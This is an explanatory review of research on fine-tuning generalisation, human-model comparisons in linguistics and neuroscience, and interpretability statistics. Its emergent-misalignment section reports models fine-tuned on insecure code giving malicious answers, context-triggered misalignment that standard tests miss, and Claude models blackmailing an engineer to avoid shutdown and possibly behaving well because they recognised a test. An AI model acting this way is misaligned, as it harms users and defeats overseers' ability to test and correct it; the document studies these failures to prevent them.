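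As a remedy, the researchers used the model's ability to reason from a prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence and work out what each document implied when combined with the others, then added its output to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often gave better results than putting the original documents in the prompt.

This fix is useful, but it mostly works by giving the model more examples. The rewriting instructions included a reversal, so the model had probably seen many of the reversed facts before the test. Developers who use this method still need to anticipate which inferences matter. The comparison also covers only one model, although researchers have found the reversal curse in several.

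### From insecure code to malicious answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the opposite problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaw, and the replies didn't mention it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the fine-tuning data contained none of this (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.

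*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, which is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

Two control conditions helped to narrow down the cause.

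| Users' requests in the fine-tuning data | Replies | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming tasks | Insecure code | Yes |
| The same tasks | Secure code | No |
| The same tasks, asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The third condition is the most informative, because the model learned to write the same code as in the first. Betley and colleagues suggested that the two conditions differed in the apparent intention behind the code. Someone who supplies flawed code for a security class is being helpful, while someone who hides a flaw in a customer's program probably isn't.

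Later experiments weakened this contrast. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the legitimate requests and found almost no misalignment when they asked ordinary questions. When they added phrases that resembled the training requests, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, though the figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without these phrases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which open models became measurably more misaligned after training on legitimate requests. A good reason for the insecure code therefore seems to reduce misalignment but does not always remove it.

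Mixing in harmless data has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 per cent. With only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, the same instruction still gave a rate of 22.3 per cent.

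They also trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A standard safety test would have missed both problems.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how widespread emergent misalignment is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and twelve open models on either secure or insecure code, then had each model complete 240 sentences. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

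They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Such a large size can't be a general requirement, though, because Turner and colleagues, using a different fine-tuning set-up, had reported 40 per cent misalignment in models with as few as 14 billion weights.

Misalignment also appeared late in training. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task at the last point where Schreiber and Goldstein detected no misalignment. They blame overtraining and conclude that developers can avoid the problem by stopping early. But the models made only one pass through 5,400 examples, which is not much training. The test also used ordinary prompts, so a model that passed it might still misbehave when a question resembles its training code.

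### A character from the training text

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed an explanation for why training a model on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens the malicious characters because they make such code more probable. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour changes on other tasks too.

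An invented example shows how this could also explain the control condition with legitimate requests. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that a reply comes from a helpful assistant rather than a malicious character. If the assistant hides a security flaw in 1 per cent of replies and the malicious character in 50 per cent, each flawed reply multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. The probability of the malicious character rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent after one flawed reply and 71 per cent after two. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it equally often, and the odds wouldn't change. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, and Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples rather than two, but fine-tuning should push a model in the same direction.

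To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features:

1. They measured how strongly each feature responded to a set of test questions in GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent.
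4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

One of the most effective features responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The second result is more important because it suggests that the feature contributed to the fine-tuned models' misalignment, not just that strengthening it can make a model misaligned.

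Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment. For example, after learning to give bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. When researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

A single evil character does not fully explain this behaviour, however. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual mistakes. Those depended more on a feature for sarcasm. Models trained on insecure code also misbehaved differently from those trained on bad advice. Dubiński and colleagues propose that models can learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts, such as questions about fishing.

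The feature might still be useful as a warning. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas misaligned answers first appeared at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. But an unknown kind of misbehaviour would be harder to catch, because the researchers chose this feature using a behaviour they already knew to look for.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the damage quickly. After 35 small training steps on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of a misaligned model's answers were misaligned, and training on good health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with 10,000 harmless conversations. The model then seemed safe on standard questions, but when it had to write its answers as Python strings, 0.41 per cent were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

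### Teaching Claude reasons

If a few thousand bad examples can change a model's general behaviour, good examples might do the same. Anthropic tested this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

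| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

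In the last kind of data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the situation is quite unlike the tests. Training on this data nevertheless matched the best result from training on imitations of the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. More importantly, the model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit that looked for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on imitations of the tests had reduced misbehaviour in the tests but did not improve the audit score.

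Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. Their results do support the view that the answers' content mattered. Before training, they had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly lower than with no extra training, so an unfamiliar situation was not enough by itself.

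But the answers to the imitation dilemmas didn't go through the same rewriting, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in the audit came from the different situation and how much from better answers. A fairer test would apply the same rewriting to both sets of answers.

In the J-space experiment on blackmail, Claude may have behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. This suggests another reason to be wary of training a model on imitations of a test. A model that has seen many similar dilemmas might learn to recognise them and behave well only in those cases.

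Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably, before teaching it to chat. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In other models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers believe that Claude had been treating the tests as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as science fiction often does. They report as evidence that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. This resembles the persona explanation, but with good characters instead of bad ones.

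Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found methods that carried over after trying others that didn't. They say they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations, and they measured success with Anthropic's own tests, which can't cover every situation in which Claude might act.

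### Which examples shaped an answer?

When a fine-tuned model does something unexpected, researchers would like to know which training examples were responsible. They could remove one example, train the model again and compare the results, but they would need a new training run for every example. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. If $L(z)$ is the model's loss on a training example $z$ and $L(q)$ is its loss on the answer in question, then removing $z$ should change $L(q)$ by about

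$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

For a language model, the loss is surprisal. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how much the loss on the training example would change if each weight increased slightly, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the answer. The table $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. An example has a large influence if training on it pushes weights that affect the answer in a direction where moving them does little to raise the loss on the other examples.

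A model with a single weight shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the model predicts the same number every time, its loss is half the squared error, and the training examples are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets the weight to their average, 3. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, and the total curvature is 3, so the method estimates that removing the 6 would change the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 would give 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because removing one of only three examples is a big change.

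In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on 6,000 similar pieces of insecure code changes the model's behaviour, but removing any one of them would probably make little difference. Researchers can add up the separate influences, but the method is bad at estimating the effect of a change as large as removing the whole set.

For a model with a billion weights, $H$ would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the loss, but developers usually stop before then. Finally, the calculation requires a trained model and an answer to explain, so researchers can use it to investigate a surprising answer but not to predict one before training.

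*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies a related idea to emergent misalignment. It compares the gradients for insecure-code examples with those for the trained models' harmful answers, to test whether the two are detectably connected.

### Predictions made before training

A method for predicting the effects of fine-tuning would have to use the training data and the original model. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open base models to follow 49 of them, one at a time. They then measured how training on each value affected all 66, using scenarios in which two values conflict.

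The score is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves. If a model followed a value in 60 per cent of scenarios before training and 80 per cent afterwards, it scores 0.5 because it closed half of the remaining gap. If it fell from 60 to 30 per cent, it scores −0.5 because it lost half of its starting rate.

The researchers found a direction for each value using the original model's activations on responses that support the value and responses that oppose it. They predicted that training on one value would strengthen another if the two directions were similar. Predictions from the best methods of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05, so training on one value may not strengthen another that has a similar description.

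No such similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value may affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The measure could help developers decide which combinations to test first, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace the tests.

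In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning on data that looks harmless. For example, fine-tuning on text that never mentions pandas can make a model more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal. The researchers averaged the original model's activations over the training data, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered questions, and treated its answers as a prediction. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

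| Favourite | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The first two predictions are close, the third greatly underestimates the change, and the last is in the wrong direction. The researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but it is unclear how anyone could choose the best multiple without knowing the outcome. Their test on code was no more convincing, because there was no emergent misalignment to predict. Unsafe answers rose from 40.75 per cent to 45.40 per cent after training on insecure code, but to 47.85 per cent after training on secure code.

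Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This may help to identify the questions most likely to get misaligned answers. But these activations contain no information about the fine-tuning data, so they can't show whether a new dataset is dangerous.

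How fine-tuning generalises also depends on the model it starts from. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly from one copy to another. Developers who fine-tune a new version of a model on old data therefore can't assume that it will generalise as the previous version did.

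## What do comparisons with human learning and brains show?

Many researchers compare language models with people to learn about people, but they may infer more than the comparisons support. When a model and a person respond alike, researchers may infer that both process language in the same way. When a model learns a grammatical rule from text alone, they may infer that children don't need to be born with it. When they can predict someone's brain activity from a model's activations, they may infer that the model computes as the brain does.

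### Larger models and slower readers

People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, so researchers can check how well a model's surprisal predicts reading times. They first predict the times from simple properties such as word length, then add surprisal and measure how much the fit improves. For years, the models that predicted text best also predicted reading times best.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in newer models. They tested how well 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion weights, predicted the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In every family, predictions got worse with each increase in model size. The larger models expected names, other nouns and adjectives more strongly than people seem to, probably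 because they had learned from far more text. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the models' prior exposure to the test passages doesn't explain the effect.

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests that reading times depend mostly on n-grams, which are short sequences of words. A bigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous word alone. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and they need more than 100 of those to plan the eye movement. That leaves little time to work out what the sentence so far means. In data from 470 readers, the Pythia models predicted reading times best at about the point in training when their surprisal most resembled that of simple n-gram models. As training continued, both the resemblance and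 the fit to reading times declined.

However, the decline isn't universal. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and compared them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much surprisal improved the predictions of total reading time. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the datasets differ in size.

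| What people read | 14M weights | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Wikipedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the news reports and the Wikipedia-style passages, models with more n-gram-like surprisal again predicted reading times better. The novel doesn't fit this explanation.

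A good fit to reading times is therefore weak evidence that people process sentences as a transformer does. Bigram counts predict the times nearly as well, even though they record only how often one word follows another. Oh and Schuler also cite experiments in which surprisal from neural models severely underestimated how much people slow down on sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". This may be because people have to go back and reinterpret the sentence, which takes time that surprisal doesn't measure.

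The choice of measure also matters. Michaelov and Levy note that more powerful models better predict the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linking hypothesis" for the assumption that connects a model's output to a human measurement. A model can look human under one such hypothesis but not under another.

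### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model to imitate people directly. In 2025, a team led by Marcel Binz fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on over ten million decisions that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Its developers see it as a contribution towards a unified theory of cognition. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts the figure and describes the dataset as valuable, but disputes the theoretical claim.

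One problem is that Centaur predicts each choice from the person's real previous choices. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, and the better machine changes halfway through. If the player switches once, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right 98 times out of 99, but it will never switch when it plays by itself.

Centaur has a similar weakness. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur made its own choices in a game of this kind, it sometimes failed to adapt at all after the rewards reversed. The original Llama model predicted people's choices less well, but it switched in a way closer to what was expected. Centaur also did worse than a specialised model on a task outside its training data.

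Other critics point out that Centaur can do things people can't, such as recalling more digits than people can and responding with superhuman reaction times (O'Grady, 2025). Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a later study suggesting that Centaur had memorised patterns in its training data. The most general objection, in *Not Even Wrong* (2025), is that a model like this could learn to predict almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people. We therefore can't infer from its success which mental processes produced people's choices.

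Centaur can still help researchers develop a theory. Its developers improved a simpler, understandable model by looking for choices that Centaur predicted but the simpler model missed. The improved model suggested that people combine several rules of thumb when they choose between options. Researchers can use Centaur to see how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and the simpler model to explain it.

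### How much language does a learner need?

A language model can test a claim about what is learnable even if it doesn't work like a person. Chomsky argued that children couldn't learn the rule for forming English questions without an inborn constraint. A network that lacked that constraint and learned the rule from evidence like a child's would be a counterexample.

Most large models fail this condition because they train on far too much text. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, give the example of Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times the size of the 100-million-word BabyLM collection.

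BabyLM is a competition to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words, mainly because they had a better architecture. Many teams tried ordering the text from easy to hard, as one might for a child, but this mostly didn't help.

These results, like Misra and Mahowald's experiments with BabyLM text, make it harder to argue that grammar can't be learned from a realistic amount of language. They don't settle the question, because BabyLM models read written words, often many times over, while children hear continuous speech. But children have advantages too, since they also see what people are talking about and can join in the conversation.

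The results also don't show that a learner can start with no biases. Futrell and Mahowald say that neural networks have "soft" biases, which make some patterns easier to learn without ruling out the others. For example, language models learn relations between nearby words more easily than relations between distant ones. Such a bias could be innate in people and useful for many things besides language. Futrell and Mahowald think the models are evidence against the idea that the necessary biases must be strict and specific to language.

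### Impossible languages

Linguists have described rules that no known human language uses, such as rules that depend on counting words. Chomsky and others argued that we can learn nothing about human language from language models because the models learn "impossible" languages with such rules as easily as real ones.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. In another, the ending that marks a verb's number came four words after the verb, so that "She cleans the old kitchen table" became "She clean the old kitchen table S". The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

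In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's work, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell wrote that only two of the impossible languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the study, replied that all of them were. The more serious challenge is that the result may not hold for other languages. In 2025, Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir applied the same method to a wider range of languages and alterations. In most cases, GPT-2 learned the impossible version about as easily as the real language.

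It is also unclear whether people can learn impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned impossible rules for Italian about as quickly and accurately as real ones. However, their brain scans differed between the two kinds of rules, and adults may not learn as infants do.

If models have no general preference for possible languages over impossible ones, they don't explain why human languages lack counting rules. But a model that learns both kinds can still be a counterexample to the claim that a particular rule of English is unlearnable. The debate often treats these separate questions as one.

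### Predicting brain activity in 21 languages

Neuroscientists compare language models with brains by building encoding models, which predict brain activity from a language model's activations. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Scan people's brains while they read or listen to a text. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity.
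2. Run the language model on the same text and record its activations.
3. Find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict the activity $y$ at one place in the brain from the activation $h$:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

4. Use the same weights to predict responses to new text, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured activity.

An encoding model is thus like a linear probe that predicts a brain measurement instead of a grammatical label.

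Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT used multilingual language models to predict brain responses in speakers of 21 languages, in a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026. According to *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026), researchers already knew that all languages activate the same brain regions, and the team wanted to find out whether brains also process different languages in the same way.

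An earlier conference abstract, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), gives details of the experiments. The researchers first scanned people listening to a passage in one of 12 languages, and with each of 20 language models they could predict activity in the brain's language network better than chance. They could also predict responses to one language after fitting the weights on the other eleven, even between language families. Finally, they fitted encoding models to existing data, including scans of English speakers reading and listening, and predicted new scans from speakers of nine more languages.

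The shared component is probably related to meaning. Word length and frequency didn't explain the results, and the researchers found no sign that similar grammar or sounds did. Predictions transferred best with language models that gave similar vectors to translations of the same sentence.

Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, compared models trained on entirely different languages, since training one model on many languages might force it to represent them alike. The models had similar internal arrangements, and an encoding model for listeners of one language could predict the brain responses of people who heard the same story in another. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that the sharing is incomplete in English-Chinese bilinguals, because each language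 changes the finer details of how the brain represents a meaning.

These studies are good evidence that brains respond to meaning in similar ways across languages. The language model serves mainly as a common system of coordinates for describing sentences, so this conclusion doesn't require it to work like a brain. Suppose one brain region responds more to sentences about people than to sentences about objects. A language model whose activations distinguish the two kinds of sentence could predict this difference, but so could labels assigned to each sentence by hand.

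For this reason, researchers also try to find out what successful predictions depend on. Mesgarani (2026) did this for AI models of speech in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, using electrodes to record directly from the brains of people listening to a podcast. Simple features, such as acoustics, speech sounds, grammar and meaning, accounted for most of the match between the models and the brain. The models also captured some aspects of meaning that lower-level speech features couldn't explain, and larger models captured more.

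Model size has opposite effects on two measures of similarity to the brain. De Varda and colleagues found that activations from larger models predicted brain activity better, but *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the reverse for surprisal. A larger model may therefore contain more of the information that affects the brain while making less human-like predictions about the next word. Fodor and colleagues found that transformers represent sentences with swapped roles as more alike than brains do, a difference that an average correlation over ordinary text could easily hide.

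Better prediction does not by itself settle whether a model works as people do. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces Meta's TRIBE v2, which learned from over 1,000 hours of fMRI scans of 720 people and predicts brain responses several times more accurately than earlier linear encoding models. Like Centaur, it learned from the human data it is meant to predict, so its accuracy is not independent evidence that it works as people do.

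### The debate in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

In an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald treat language models as model systems, somewhat as biologists treat fruit flies. Researchers can examine the models' internal workings, alter them and use them to develop hypotheses about people. Futrell and Mahowald don't think that models replace linguistic theory, because researchers need its concepts to describe what both models and people have learned.

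Johan Bolhuis and colleagues reply that language models are "useless for linguistics". In their view, human language depends on a system in the mind that generates hierarchical structures, while a language model only learns probabilities of strings. Futrell and Mahowald answer that training on strings doesn't limit a system to representing strings. Children also hear a stream of sounds without being shown the structure of the sentences. A grammar can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, for example by giving a probability to each way of building a phrase. This answer seems right, and the experiments on filler-gap sentences support it.

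Elliot Murphy and colleagues accept that models capture statistical regularities but deny that they infer grammar as people do. Futrell and Mahowald concede that models don't always generalise as people do, and claim only that models learn the kinds of structure linguists describe.

Philip Resnik's objection is harder to answer. He imagines aliens who learn to write English by reading everything people have written, and asks why we should expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but many sharks detect electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Resnik also thinks that language divides into very different subproblems, which makes it less likely that two systems will solve them all the same way.

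Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have exaggerated these divisions, and that neural networks for vision have turned out to resemble the visual system. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, because it would make them question their assumptions about what catching prey requires. That is a good reason to study the shark, but in giving it they largely concede Resnik's point about mechanisms. Scientists who discovered the shark's electric sense would still have to study dolphins to learn that dolphins use echoes.

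Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips make a related criticism. They accept that language models are useful for estimating how difficult a sentence is, but say that psycholinguists also want to know what the mind does at each step of understanding it. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers must say which of Marr's levels they are explaining, and argue that evidence of similar representations is growing. The reading-time studies support Nair and Phillips here, because surprisal can predict where people slow down without showing what their minds are doing at that moment.

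Several other commentators object that models learn in a different order from children, know mostly written English and don't use language to pursue goals with other people. Futrell and Mahowald accept much of this, but warn against assuming that models won't improve. Future experiments could use speech, more languages and models that interact. This is a fair answer to the claim that models can never be informative about children, but it doesn't support any conclusion about children until someone does the experiments.

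### Possible and actual explanations

In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue that the two sides often disagree because they expect different things of an explanation. A how-possibly explanation shows how something could happen, while a how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that produces it.

Their example of the former is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own type. Separate areas formed even when only a third of a counter's neighbours had to match it. The model showed that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, though it didn't show why any real city is segregated. Similarly, a network that learns a grammatical rule can show that a particular inborn constraint isn't necessary for learning it, even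 if children learn the rule differently.

Suzuki and Sugawara argue that a model can explain how people actually use language only if it takes the same kind of input as people, predicts their behaviour broadly, and has internal workings that correspond to the brain's at some suitable level of description. They conclude that current language models don't meet these conditions.

Ladyman and Nefdt defend a looser standard, on which a model can be scientifically good without revealing causes or mechanisms. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions accurately, so their models captured something real about the planets' motion. Suzuki and Sugawara report that Jordan Kodner and colleagues use the same example against language models, as a case of accurate prediction without explanation. Both uses are fair, because the astronomers' models predicted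 well but were wrong about why the planets appeared where they did.

Shah and colleagues suggest comparing models that differ in one respect to find out which properties a humanlike behaviour depends on. A single model that behaves like people is at most a "proof of possibility". Ahuja and colleagues made such a comparison by varying only the training objective, and found that a different objective was enough for networks to learn the hierarchical rule for questions, which earlier networks had failed to learn. Their result is also a reason for caution about negative findings, because the earlier failure could have been mistaken for evidence that learners need an inborn constraint.

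## How reliable are the findings, and is full understanding a realistic aim?

A well-known brain-scanning experiment also shows how false findings can arise. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many it made. If a scan covers 50,000 places and a test wrongly picks out an inactive place one time in a thousand, it will pick out about 50 places in a brain with no activity.

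Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this study. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this from the activations with some success.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations, but not all false findings. A random network gives each word its own random vector, so its activations still carry information about which words a text contains. A probe trained on those activations can learn that "dreadful" usually appears in bad reviews. Méloux and colleagues list similar results for most of the main methods. For example, sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and flexible maps like those of Sutter and colleagues can match an algorithm to a random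 network.

### Testing an explanation against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The score of an explanation $e$ is then its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts})\big]$$

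Here $q$ is a question and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy already fits this pattern. Each question is what the network will output after a swap, and an accuracy of 90 per cent corresponds to an average error of 0.1. Researchers would also report how uncertain the score is and compare it with the score they would expect if the explanation were wrong.

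For a probe, the comparison works as follows:

1. Train the probe on the real model's activations and record its accuracy.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones, train a new probe in the same way, and record its accuracy. Repeat this $B$ times.
3. Count the random networks on which the probe did at least as well as on the real model. If there are $k$ of them, calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

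With 100 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven of them match the real model, $p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This test gives the probe a random network instead of the random labels used in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore do better than guessing by using information that was already in the model's input. The sentiment result also doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment, especially since its advantage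 over the random networks tended to grow in later layers.

The choice of which parts of the network to randomise determines what the test can show. To study geography in Pythia-160m, Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the learned vectors for the input tokens. A probe could predict about 45 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates from those vectors alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. Most of the map was therefore in the token vectors before the first layer, as we might expect if it comes from the word counts that Karkada and colleagues studied. The test could show whether the layers improved the map, but testing whether the model had learned a map at all would have required randomising the token vectors too.

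A random network is an easy opponent, and beating it leaves other problems open. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is noisy | A different random seed or set of sentences gives a different answer | Repeating the analysis, and correcting for the number of comparisons |
| No explanation of the chosen kind fits well | A researcher looks for linear features where the model uses a more complicated code | Reporting how much the best explanation leaves out |
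| Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two circuits could produce the behaviour alone | Intervening in more ways, or reporting every explanation that fits |
| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A researcher decodes a property and concludes that the model computes it | Comparing with random networks, or making a weaker claim |

They consider the third problem the most serious. A tiny network shows why intervening in more ways can help. Two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, A still gives the right output, and vice versa. A test that only removes parts will therefore accept A alone, B alone or both as the explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation rules out the one that uses both units, but doesn't decide between A and B. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, however, the output changes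 to 1, which B alone can't explain. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A alone. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

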